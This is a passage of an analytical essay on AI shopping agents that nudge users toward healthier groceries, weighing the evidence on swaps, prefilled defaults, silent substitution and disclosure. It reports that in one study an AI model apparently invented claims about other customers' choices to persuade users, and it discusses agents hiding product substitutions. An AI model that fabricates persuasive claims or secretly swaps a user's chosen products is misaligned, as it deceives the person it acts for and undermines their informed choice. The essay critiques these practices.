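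The additions had no consistent benefit. In 18 tests comparing the groups' progress towards six dietary goals, such as calories and salt, only one difference was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. People with the counselling version used the chatbot on more days than those with the basic one, but their moods did not improve. One user complained that the chatbot had described snacking as a way to fuel the body, which could encourage the habit.

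In an earlier test, readers preferred about 65 per cent of the reworded messages to the originals. The better wording pleased people but did not change what they ate, just as Bunten's different messages did not change what shoppers bought.

The trial is a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. It used Llama 3 8B, a small model even in 2024, and the counselling feature had no access to users' food diaries. The researchers also excluded meal recommendations for safety reasons, although users asked for them. An agent with a record of which crisps someone buys can suggest a specific alternative and put it in the basket, which none of these chatbots could do.

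### What an accepted offer shows about a preference

When the June shopper accepts reduced-salt crisps, the agent learns more than if she had failed to notice a change, because she saw both packets and chose one. But she may have chosen it for any of several reasons. Koutoukidis and colleagues told people to accept a swap if they would eat it gladly, or if they were prepared to eat it to cut down on saturated fat. Bunten's swaps were always cheaper than the original, so some people may have accepted them to save money. Others may accept a swap because they feel guilty or don't mind which packet they get.

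Suppose an agent offers reduced-salt crisps to 1,000 shoppers. Of those who would prefer them, 80 per cent accept, as do half of those who don't mind either way. Ten per cent of those who prefer their usual crisps also accept, perhaps out of guilt or by mistake.

| What the shopper prefers | Shoppers | Accept once | Accept twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-salt crisps | 150 | 120 | 96 |
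| Either | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| Her usual crisps | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 265 | 141 |

In this example, the overall acceptance rate is about 27 per cent, as in Grummon's trial. Only 45 per cent of people who accept once prefer the reduced-salt crisps, compared with 68 per cent of those who accept twice, provided that the second decision doesn't just repeat the first. A refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance, because 86 per cent of people who refuse prefer their usual crisps. With different numbers, a refusal could be weaker evidence, particularly if many shoppers dismissed offers without reading them.

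Her later choices are more informative. If she tries the new crisps and next time asks for them by name, she probably likes them. In the Israeli experiment, people added more healthier products without being prompted, and nearly 80 per cent of that increase lasted after the prompts ended. If she goes back to her old brand and accepts the swap again each week, the agent can't be sure whether she values the reminder or has got used to clicking yes. Wu and colleagues saw about as many switches late in their trial as early on, and suggest that some people may have kept returning to their original products.

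An agent can also infer little about other foods from one accepted swap. Forwood's shoppers were almost twice as likely to accept a swap for pasta as for crisps, and someone who doesn't mind less salt in her crisps may mind it a great deal in her soup. Before an agent starts buying the reduced-salt crisps automatically, it could ask her whether she wants them every week.

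## Filling the basket with healthier products by default

An agent can put the reduced-salt crisps in the June shopper's basket by default, without offering the swap first. It would mark the change clearly and include a button to reverse it. In trials, most shoppers kept at least some of the food that researchers had put in their online carts, so defaults look far more powerful than swap offers. But people can leave a product in a basket for reasons that have little to do with wanting it.

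### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher under opt-out, or about 27 percentage points higher in the studies that recorded a yes-or-no choice. The results varied widely, with a significant increase in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and a decrease in two.

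The simplest explanation is effort. To get her old crisps back, the shopper has to find them and make a decision she had hoped to delegate. According to *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, people weigh the mental effort of a decision against the value of getting it right. One packet of crisps matters little, so a few taps may be enough to deter her from switching back.

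A default can also look like advice. Shoppers may assume a company had a good reason to preselect a product, and the June shopper may assume her agent remembered what she said in January. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects where people were likely to read them as recommendations or as the status quo.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining its equivalent. According to *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a preselected product becomes the shopper's reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss. With repeat groceries, this could work against the agent, because a shopper who has bought the same crisps for months may feel the loss of her usual brand instead.

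All three explanations apply only if she has noticed the new crisps. She may instead pay without looking and get the crisps the agent chose, whether or not she would have wanted them.

### Trials with prefilled carts

*A Default Option to Enhance Nutrition Within Financial Constraints* (Coffino and Hormes, 2018) tested the idea on 59 female students, who chose a cart of groceries online with a budget equal to the maximum American food benefit. For a second round of the same task, the researchers offered some students $10 for choosing nutritious food, gave others nutrition advice and gave the rest a prefilled cart. The students with prefilled carts chose more nutritious food and fewer calories than those who received advice. However, the purchases were hypothetical.

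Two follow-ups recruited people who used food pantries, which give free food to people who can't afford enough. *A "default option" while online grocery shopping to enhance nutrition* (Coffino, 2017) describes the first, in which 27 people started with a cart that met nutritional guidelines and could change anything in it, while 23 read a brochure. The prefilled group bought more fruit, vegetables and wholegrains, and less fat and sodium. Group assignment accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in sodium and 47 per cent of the variation in saturated fat. These effects are very large, partly because the whole cart was healthy to begin with, so anyone who left it unchanged counted as a healthy shopper.

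The second follow-up had 38 participants and lasted five weeks. The prefilled group's baskets remained more nutritious than those of the group that received nutrition education. The prefilled group's calories crept up after the first prefilled shop but stayed below the education group's.

*Effect of Financial Incentives and Default Options on Food Choices of Adults* (Rummo and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger trial, which compared prefilled carts with no intervention. The researchers asked 2,744 Americans who had received food benefits to shop for a week's groceries in an experimental online store. Some got half-price fruit and vegetables, some got carts prefilled with produce tailored to them, some got both and some got neither. In the two groups with prefilled carts, 93 and 96 per cent bought prefilled produce. In the groups without prefilled carts, 46 per cent bought those items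 at full price and 53 per cent at half price.

The 93 per cent includes everyone who kept at least one prefilled item, as Rummo explained in a talk summarised in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds September 15, 2023* (2023). Prefilled carts had a more modest effect on spending, raising the share of the budget spent on fruit and vegetables by 7.8 percentage points, from roughly 14 to 22 per cent. The discount alone raised it by 4.7 points, and the two together by 13.0. Nobody paid for or received the food, so keeping an unwanted item cost nothing. About two thirds of participants said they would support the prefilled carts. Rummo did not test whether the effect would last, and he doubted that a change of this size would improve people's health on its own.

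Two small trials added food to people's carts during their real grocery shopping. Hollis-Hansen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility and implementation of a grocery shopping intervention for adults*, recruited 65 people who had type 2 diabetes or were at risk of it. Everyone received healthy recipes for three weeks. Each week, the researchers also logged in to the grocery accounts of 23 participants and added four to nine of the ingredients. Between 82 and 95 per cent of this group kept at least one added item each week, even though the researchers counted a change of pack size as a rejection. The group's groceries also became more nutritious than those of the people who received only the recipes.

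Of the 21 people with prefilled carts who answered the exit survey, 13 found the carts somewhat useful, four found them very useful and four found them no use at all. Across the trial, the main complaints included recipes that others in the household wouldn't eat, such as lentil stew. The researchers tracked purchases rather than meals, so some of the healthier food may have gone uneaten.

In the most recent trial, researchers tried to avoid that problem by choosing recipes to suit each family's tastes. *Effects of an optimal defaults grocery shopping intervention on household grocery purchases* (2026) reports on 69 families with children aged two to five at risk of obesity. All of them received recipes for two weeks, and half also had the ingredients added to their Instacart carts in advance. On a standard index of diet quality, the prefilled group's groceries improved by 5.4 per cent from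 before the trial, while the other group's worsened by 8.3 per cent. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the decline among families who received only recipes. The prefilled carts may have prevented a similar decline, or it may have been chance in such a small sample. When the researchers counted only food from the participating shops, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

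Instacart supported the trial, and its software filled the carts. In a University at Buffalo press release, *Study* (2025), an Instacart manager presents the result as evidence that the company's technology can make healthy choices easier. Instacart has an interest in that conclusion, although the families paid for their groceries as usual and could remove anything they didn't want.

It would be a mistake to set these figures beside the 27 per cent of swaps that shoppers accepted in the largest recent swap trial. That percentage counts offers, while the 93 per cent counts people who kept at least one item. Suppose a cart contains eight prefilled products and a shopper has a 30 per cent chance of keeping each one, independently of the others. The chance that she keeps at least one is

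1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

So if people kept 30 per cent of items, close to the acceptance rate for swaps, 94 per cent of them could still have kept at least one. A fairer comparison is the British swap trial with a fixed shopping list, in which 53 per cent of people accepted at least one offer. Even then, the tasks differ, because accepting a swap means giving up a product one has just chosen, whereas Rummo's carts contained vegetables before shoppers had chosen anything.

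### The dispute over how well nudges work

Researchers disagree about whether nudges have much effect on average, and prefilled carts may or may not be typical nudges. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. Nudges that changed how options were arranged, a group that includes defaults, worked best. Food choices responded up to 2.5 times as strongly as other kinds of behaviour.

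These averages may be too high because of publication bias. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small study can reach significance only if it happens to find a large effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias. Some models estimate how likely journals are to publish each kind of result, and others test whether less precise studies report larger effects. The researchers ran the analysis on all the results, then on only the most precise one from each study.

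| Nudges | Uncorrected average | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes to how options are arranged | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The corrected figure for food is 0.27, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from no average effect to a large one. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in almost every category, and they accept that some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

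Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that this variation matters more than the average. The correction assumes that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well. The blog's own analysis uses only positive results and puts their average at 0.37 after correction, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

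Defaults are good candidates for the few nudges that work well. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also found corrected averages close to zero but named defaults as an exception. It based that exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. That meta-analysis found no sign that publication bias had inflated its result, but warned that its tests are unreliable when effects vary as much as these did. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a later review of 78 attempts to reduce meat-eating in canteens and restaurants. Defaults cut meat consumption by 54 per cent on average, and no other type of nudge had a significant effect, but only 12 of the 78 attempts used defaults.

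Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon's meta-analysis of healthy-eating nudges, as summarised in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, found that making healthy food easier to reach had larger effects than attractive graphics or nutrition labels. This fits the swap trials, in which rewording an offer made no difference. In *The Effectiveness of Interventions Delivered Using Digital Food Environments*, Wyse, Jackson and colleagues (2021) looked only at real online food orders. Across seven studies, they found that health measures of all kinds reduced the orders' energy content by about a third of a standard deviation.

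Later work has supported smaller average effects but hasn't settled the question. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and training, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, published in October 2026, describes another synthesis in which the average effect of nudges fell from 0.27 to about zero after a correction for small studies. Its authors warn that such corrections can lower estimates too much.

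Governments' own trials avoid most publication bias because researchers can obtain the complete record. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, 126 trials by two American nudge units raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. But that comparison excluded changes to defaults, so it is no reason to assume that the results for prefilled carts are overstated by the same proportion.

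The choice of measure probably matters more for those carts than the correction does. Replication Index traces the largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, to a cafeteria study of portion sizes. The researchers recorded how much of the main course people ate, and everyone who finished it got the same score. This made the differences between people look artificially small, which inflated the effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. Similarly, the share of shoppers who keep an item will always be high if it is already in the cart. The change in the whole basket is a better guide to what the default achieved, and in Rummo's trial that was about 8 percentage points of spending.

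### Why keeping a product is weak evidence of consent

A grocer whose customers kept 80 per cent of its healthier substitutes can't conclude that most customers preferred them, because some may have kept them to avoid the effort of changing them back. Suppose an agent replaces everyone's crisps with a reduced-salt packet. Users' losses from the change are spread evenly from −$1 (a gain of a dollar) for those who most prefer the new packet to $1 for those who most prefer the old one. Each user changes the crisps back only if her loss is larger than the effort of reviewing and correcting the basket.

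If avoiding that effort is worth 10 cents to users, everyone with a loss below 10 cents keeps the new crisps. That range covers $1.10 of the $2 spread, or 55 per cent of users. If avoiding it is worth 60 cents, the range covers $1.60, or 80 per cent. Tastes are the same in both cases, with half the users preferring their old crisps.

| Effort of changing the crisps back | Keep the new crisps | Keep them but prefer the old ones | Would switch to the new ones if the old ones were the default |
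|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 55% | 5% | 45% |
| 60 cents | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| $1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The last column reverses the experiment. When effort is worth 60 cents, 80 per cent of users end up with reduced-salt crisps if the agent puts them in the basket, compared with 20 per cent if it offers them beside the old ones. Opinion is evenly divided, but you couldn't tell that from either number.

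*The Application of Optimal Defaults to Improve Elementary School Lunch Selections* (2018) describes a trial that gave the families of 127 first-grade pupils either a healthy preset lunch menu or a standard one, and let them change it. All but one of the families with the healthy menu kept it, and so did every family with the standard menu. Because families tended to keep whichever menu they were given, a school that tried only the healthy one could have mistaken their acceptance of the default for approval of the food.

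The example also undermines the common defence that healthy defaults leave people better off by their own standards, because users do equally well on average under either default. If the effort of switching is valued at 60 cents, users gain an average of 4 cents each from the new default, after subtracting the losses of those who keep crisps they like less and the effort of those who change them back. They would gain the same 4 cents if the old crisps were the default and those who cared enough switched to the new ones.

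The argument for the healthier default must therefore rest on harm that users leave out of those valuations. If each packet of the old crisps did 20 cents of neglected harm, the healthier default would prevent that harm for an extra 60 users in every 100, a benefit of 12 cents per user. At 10 cents of effort, the default would prevent it for only ten more users in every 100, a benefit of 2 cents per user. This advantage is real if the 20-cent estimate is right, but the estimate comes from whoever designed the agent, and users keeping the crisps does not confirm it.

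More reassuringly, *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which people were more susceptible to a nudge if they already wanted the option it favoured. If that holds for groceries, a low-salt default will mostly affect people like the January shopper, who asked for less salt. The school lunch results are evidence against this, unless nearly all the families in each group happened to want the menu they got.

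A user who overrides a default gives much better evidence of what she wants than one who keeps it. In the example, a user who takes 60 cents' worth of trouble to get her old crisps back must prefer them by more than 60 cents. An agent should therefore learn a lot from one override and little from several weeks in which she left the basket alone. If it instead counts each delivery of reduced-salt crisps as her choice, its record of what she wants will gradually become wrong. By August, "the usual" will mean the reduced-salt crisps, and her order history will appear to confirm a preference that the agent created.

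To check, the agent could sometimes fill the basket with her old brand instead. If she keeps whichever packet it puts in, she is either indifferent or not looking. The agent could also make overrides easier and see whether more people use them, since someone who preferred the new crisps wouldn't switch back just because the override button was larger.

### When nobody reviews the basket

In the prefilled-cart trials with real purchases, people saw what the researchers had added. All 21 people with prefilled carts who answered the diabetes trial's exit survey remembered seeing them. They had a reason to look at their carts because they still had to do the rest of the week's shopping. People whose agent builds the whole basket would not have that reason.

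Suppose only 20 of every 100 users open the basket before it ships. Changing the crisps takes those users 10 cents of effort, so 45 per cent of them, or nine people, switch back. The other 91 users receive the reduced-salt packet. Retention is higher than in the earlier case with 60 cents of effort, even though changing the crisps is much easier, because 80 of the 91 never opened the basket. A company that reported only the 91 per cent would give the impression that users were satisfied with the crisps, when most had not seen the change.

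If people never open the basket, whoever sets the default decides what they eat, and their right to override it is only formal. The same is true once the deadline for changes has passed, as happens each week with the meal service that ships whatever its software has picked. In the example, this is like raising the effort above a dollar, where everyone keeps the new crisps even though half of them would rather not.

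People rarely review their pensions either, and automatic enrolment is one of the most widely admired nudges. But a worker who discovers after two months that her employer enrolled her can often stop contributing and still has the money she saved, whereas a shopper can't return crisps she has eaten. One packet matters little, though, and she can correct next week's order. A default she never reviews does the most harm when the agent repeats it for months or when the product matters more to her, such as the only food her child will eat.

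Because a user may not review her basket, a cautious agent might fill in healthier versions only when she opens it, and buy her usual products otherwise. The people who pay the least attention would then lose some of the health benefit. Whether an agent may buy anything unasked depends on the authority the user has given it.

### Silent substitution

A silent substitution can look almost identical to a prefilled basket, since both put reduced-salt crisps in the basket and let the shopper replace them before she pays. Someone who considers any reversible change a nudge could therefore say that the missing label makes no difference. They could add that food manufacturers have gradually lowered the salt in many recipes without announcing it, and that most customers neither noticed nor minded.

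Without the label, though, an override costs much more, and a nudge is supposed to leave costs roughly unchanged. Suppose the basket contains 40 products and the shopper needs five seconds to compare each one with what she meant to buy. Finding one unmarked change takes her 200 seconds, which is worth $1 if she values her time at $18 an hour. Finding a marked change takes five seconds, or 2.5 cents. With the same spread of tastes as before, 51 per cent of users would keep the marked crisps, while all of them would keep the unmarked ones. This assumes that they suspect a change, since otherwise they have no reason to check.

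If the agent swaps products without telling the shopper, the default also can't work in most of the usual ways. She can't take the new crisps as advice or grow attached to them if she doesn't know they are there. The swap succeeds only to the extent that she fails to notice it, so it is better described as a decision by the agent than as a nudge, even if she could in theory have reversed it. She can't reverse it if the agent makes the change after she has paid.

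The comparison with manufacturers is flawed because an agent that substitutes products changes the user's choice, whereas a company that reformulates its crisps changes its own product and prints the new salt content on the packet. The agent acts on the user's behalf, and she relies on it to buy what she asked for. If she discovers one hidden substitution, she may reasonably start checking all 40 products herself and lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

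If a customer leaves the choice of soup open, an agent that picks a low-salt one isn't replacing anything the customer chose. But when the June shopper says "the usual", she means a specific packet in her order history. The January request for less salt might justify putting a different packet in the basket, but not hiding the change from her.

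## Telling users that they are being steered

If an agent marks the reduced-salt crisps in the June basket, the shopper can see what it changed, but she may still not know why it picked that packet or what else it does to reduce her salt intake. In a full disclosure, the agent would tell her that it steers her choices, what goal it steers toward, what method it uses and which items it changed.

A shopper who knows that the agent steers can decide how closely to check its work, and if she also knows the goal, she can decide whether she shares it. Knowing the method helps her look in the right place. If the agent lists salty products last, she needs to scroll down, and if it prefills her basket, she needs to review what's in it. To reverse a swap, she needs to know which item the agent replaced. A line in the terms of service such as "we may personalise your basket to support your wellbeing"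 would tell her that the agent steers and hint at the goal, but it wouldn't tell her where to look or which item was swapped.

### Defending a policy and marking each instance

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein proposed the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They thought it was a good guide for private companies too.

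An agent could pass this test without telling the shopper, because the test only requires that the company could defend what it does. A grocer might announce that its agent replaces salty snacks with milder ones, and many people might approve. But the June shopper, who missed the announcement, would still get crisps she hadn't ordered. The test works better against goals that a company would be embarrassed to admit.

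Bovens set a stricter standard by wanting each instance of influence to be visible, not only its type disclosed, so that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) explains this distinction. A grocer discloses the type when it announces that its agent favours low-salt food, and makes an instance visible when it marks the particular crisps affected.

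According to *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), a 2011 House of Lords report took a similar view. The report considered direct disclosure more ethical, but accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller openness might make them less effective. That compromise suits a cafeteria, where anyone can see that the fruit is at the front, but not a shopping agent, whose user sees only what it shows her.

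### When influence is manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and disclosure prevents manipulation on only some of their accounts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, an agent that tells users when it swaps a product and explains the swap isn't manipulating them.

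Sunstein has offered a different definition, in which influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. A labelled swap might still be manipulative by this definition. If the shopper reads the label, dislikes the change and keeps the new crisps because switching back is a nuisance, the agent has relied on her inertia even though it told her about the swap.

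Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator regards as faulty. By this definition, an agent that accurately reports how much salt is in a bag isn't manipulating her, but one that knowingly exaggerates the danger of a single bag is, even if it admits that it wants her to eat less salt. Other philosophers count some kinds of pressure as manipulation, so an agent that nags her every week could be manipulating her even if it is honest about its purpose.

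Michaelsen suggests that people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what its aim is in order to deliberate freely. That may be enough in a cafeteria, but a shopping agent's user also needs to know how the agent is steering them and which items are affected.

### Whether disclosure weakens a nudge

Most experiments suggest that an agent can be open about steering users and still be effective, although Bovens suspected that nudges "typically work best in the dark". The experiments also suggest that many people don't take in the disclosure.

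Loewenstein and colleagues asked at least 758 people, all alumni of Carnegie Mellon University or readers of the New York Times, to complete a mock advance directive. An advance directive records what treatment someone would want if they were near death and too ill to say. The mock form asked about five treatments, such as resuscitation and dialysis, and came with answers already ticked. The researchers randomly chose whether the ticked answers favoured prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. They told some people about the defaults beforehand and others only afterwards.

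Among people who didn't know about the default, 47 per cent chose comfort when it was the default and 30 per cent when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who were warned, the figures were 51 and 41 per cent, a gap of about 10 points. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked in advance, and people who had just learned about the default still showed an 11-point gap.

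The researchers concluded that defaults still work when people are told about them, but the warning may have removed about two fifths of the effect. People also learned from the warning that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat their own as advice. A shopping agent's notice would work differently, since it would present the swap as a recommendation. When the researchers asked about people's overall goal for their care, the defaults made no difference. More than three quarters of each group chose comfort, perhaps because they already had firm views. A shopper with a strong preference for one brand of crisps might be just as hard to steer.

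Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found no such weakening in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016). In one of their experiments, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at an American university. A sign stated whether it came with whipped cream by default, and some people also saw a sign disclosing the purpose of the default. Without the disclosure, 100 per cent took cream when it was the default and 6 per cent when it wasn't. With the disclosure, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent.

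Disclosure did change what people thought of whoever set the default. In another experiment, 779 people imagined renting a flat with optional upgrades. They chose about twice as many when the upgrades were included by default, whether or not the landlord disclosed his intention. Disclosure reduced the number of luxury upgrades they chose from 6.1 to 4.9, regardless of the default, but didn't change how many environmentally friendly ones they chose. People seem to have given his wishes less weight when they thought he stood to gain.

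Another 817 people rated a landlord as more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, if he disclosed the default's influence before they chose rather than afterwards. An agent should therefore tell users about a swap when they review their order, rather than waiting until the receipt.

Steffel and colleagues think that people can't resist a default just by knowing about it, because they still begin by thinking of reasons to keep it. But asking people to say why they preferred one option or the other reduced the default's effect. An agent could do something similar for the few items it has changed by showing the user the old and new products side by side and asking which she wants.

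Other laboratory results mostly agree. In tests published by Hendrik Bruns and four colleagues in 2018, a default amount nudged people in Germany and the Netherlands to contribute to cutting carbon emissions. Telling them about the default's influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference, with between 210 and 333 people in each main comparison. Michaelsen found one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure clearly weakened the effect. In that study, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when the default was disclosed.

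There is less evidence about food. Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder moved the unhealthy snacks away from the till of a railway station shop and put healthy ones in their place. Marchiori (2017) reports that sales of healthy food nearly doubled over a week, though others put the increase at almost 50 per cent. Michaelsen reports that disclosing the nudge made no detectable difference.

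Members of the same group later moved fruit to the front counter of a Dutch hospital takeaway (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*). The takeaway sold 90 pieces of fruit in the week before the change, 156 in the week with the fruit in front and 164 in a later week that added a sign. The experiment had no comparison shop, and in the four weeks between the two trials, with the fruit back in its old place, sales ranged from 90 to 140 pieces. The sign read only "We help you make healthy choices". This stated the goal but did not tell customers that the fruit had been moved, so they may have taken the sign for an advertisement.

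*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, people followed disclosed nudges slightly more often than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. The difference disappeared when the analysis included only experiments that also had a group with no nudge. Estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from −0.09 to 0.40. Some of the apparent benefit may also have come from disclosure notices that asked participants to help the researchers, since the request itself could have influenced them.

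The evidence therefore indicates that disclosing a default usually does little to weaken its effect, but not that disclosure strengthens it. Nearly 90% of the results were about defaults, and the only two about food came from the hospital takeaway.

Disclosure may also make little difference because people miss it. Michaelsen cites several experiments in which about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge or its disclosure. In another pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed that an option had been ticked for them, and almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. If customers don't take in a grocer's notice, the grocer looks honest without having informed them. It could check whether they understood by asking a sample of them after checkout which items the agent had changed.

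Some disclosures provoke resistance. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes a study in which people booking trips learned that their choices were predictable, then deliberately picked options that didn't match their stated preferences. A shopper may react worse to "we predicted you would like these" than to a reminder of what she asked for earlier.

### Plain facts and persuasive wording

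An agent can be open about its goal and still choose its words to persuade. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested how much wording matters. The researchers asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. Each person stated their preferences and then saw four options that fitted those preferences equally well. Two were greener, such as coffee in recyclable pouches or a hotel with an environmental certificate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option, and the researchers varied how it described the greener ones.

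| Explanation of the greener options | What it might tell a coffee buyer | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | The coffee suits your taste | 51% |
| Plain fact | It also has recycled packaging | 54% |
| Positive framing | By choosing it, you help to reduce landfill | 69% |
| Social norm | Many similar customers chose it for its packaging | 67% |

The plain fact barely changed what people chose, even with a green badge beside it. People noticed the information and rated explanations that included it as more useful than those that left it out. Positive framing and social norms changed many more people's choices and made choosing feel easier, without making people less satisfied with what they chose. But the choices were hypothetical, the options had invented names and no prices, and the experiment was about the environment rather than health.

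Suppose a grocery agent tells its user, "You asked for less salt, so I look for lower-salt products", and adds that most shoppers like her have already switched. She knows its goal, but she doesn't know that it chose the second remark to influence her. Persuasive wording is a method of steering, so an agent that discloses only its goal hasn't fully disclosed what it is doing. If the percentages in the table carried over to crisps, 15 in 100 shoppers would take the reduced-salt packet because of the framing rather than the fact itself.

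The remark about other shoppers might also be false. Halimeh and colleagues had a second model check the environmental claims, and it found 99 per cent of them accurate, but the check covered packaging and certificates, not other customers. The prompt gave Claude the user's preferences and the product's attributes but no sales data, so Claude apparently invented the customers who had "widely chosen" the coffee. A health agent that did this would be deceiving its user, even if it was open about its goal.

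Framing can be honest and helpful. If a user's usual crisps contain 0.45 grams of salt a bag and the suggested ones contain 0.30 grams, the agent could truthfully describe the swap as "a third less salt" or as 0.15 grams less, which is 2.5 per cent of the British daily limit for adults. Either description may help a user who can't tell whether 0.30 grams is a lot. But an agent that always picks the more impressive figure is arguing for the swap, and the user could judge it better with both.

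Halimeh and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their persuasive intent, and expect persuasive explanations to work anyway. They didn't test this, and the research they rely on is mostly about defaults. A default can work through inertia even on someone who distrusts it, but a persuasive sentence probably depends more on trust. Michaelsen's review reports mixed results for disclosing appeals to social norms. Disclosure made no difference in an experiment on charitable giving, but it weakened the effect in one that encouraged people to choose a risky lottery.

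### Standard labels for shopping agents

Bartholomew and his fellow law professor Samuel Becher want regulators to standardise what shopping agents disclose. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), they propose "algorithmic nutrition labels". A label could show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. Independent auditors would verify the labels, and anyone could inspect them.

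Users could learn from such a label that an agent steers, and if it listed a weight for low salt, they would also learn a goal and part of the method. The June shopper still wouldn't know that her crisps had changed. In Bovens's terms, the label discloses the type of influence but not the instances, so she would also need a notice in her basket.

The weights may also be hard to publish. A company can print the numbers in a simple ranking formula, but a language model that picks a soup during a conversation may have none that anyone can read. Auditors could instead test its behaviour by placing 1,000 orders for salted crisps from dummy accounts and comparing what they ordered with what arrived. If the agent swapped 120 packets but marked only 90 of the swaps, the label could show 30 unmarked swaps per 1,000 orders. Shoppers could understand that figure more easily than a list of weights.

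Bartholomew and Becher point out that consumer law assumes a person is reading and deliberating when she buys. Their labels would have the same weakness if they depended on busy shoppers to read them. *Transparent by choice*, a study of online defaults, criticizes current transparency practice for flooding people with convoluted legal information. The audits therefore seem more valuable than the labels, because regulators and journalists can act on the results even if most customers never look. Bartholomew and Becher also want every agent to have an off button, which would let a shopper act on what she learned.

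### A notice for the June order

If the agent had filled the June basket with lower-salt versions, it could show this notice at review:

> In January you asked for help to eat less salt, so we replaced two of your usual products. The new ones will arrive unless you change them back.
>
> Crisps: 0.30 g of salt a bag instead of 0.45 g, same price. *Change back*
>
> Cottage pie: 1.4 g of salt instead of 2.1 g, 20p more. *Change back*
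>
> We also list lower-salt products first when you search. *Turn this off*

The notice covers all four things, though some of them only in part.

| What to disclose | What the shopper learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| That the agent steers | It replaced products she usually buys | Whether it would have done so without her request |
| The goal | Less salt, as she asked in January | Whether the grocer has other aims, such as a higher profit |
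| The method | A default in the basket and the order of search results | How much weight salt has against price and taste |
| The items | Both swaps, with the old and new figures | Which products the search placed too low for her to see |

Most of the gaps in the last column concern how the agent behaves in general, so an audited label could fill them. For the search results, the agent could add a button that sorts them without regard to salt.

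The wording is deliberately plain. It makes no claims about other shoppers or her heart, and it gives the amounts of salt instead of "a third less", which would be true of both products. The coffee and hotel experiment suggests that a more persuasive version might lead more people to keep the swaps. But if a shopper keeps them after reading this version, that is somewhat better evidence that she wants them.

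The notice takes about 20 seconds to read, far less time than checking the whole basket, and it lets the shopper decide on each of the two swaps separately. Swapping the pie saves nearly five times as much salt as swapping a bag of crisps, so she might sensibly keep the new pie and take her old crisps back.

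## Who decides what is healthier, and who profits

The notice for the June order lists grams of salt, which the shopper can check against the packet. An agent that steers toward "healthier" food in general has to weigh salt against sugar, fat and fibre, and someone has to choose the weights. Nutritionists have built several scoring systems that do this, and the systems sometimes rate the same food differently.

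### Scoring a bag of crisps

In the mid-2000s, Britain's Food Standards Agency developed a score for Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, which used it to restrict food advertising to children. A food gets up to 10 penalty points each for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium per 100 grams. It then loses up to 5 points each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. A food with a final score of 4 or more counts as "less healthy".

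Suppose the shopper's crisps come in 30-gram bags and are otherwise typical. Her usual bag has 0.45 grams of salt and the reduced-salt one has 0.30.

| Per 100 g | Usual crisps | Points | Reduced-salt crisps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
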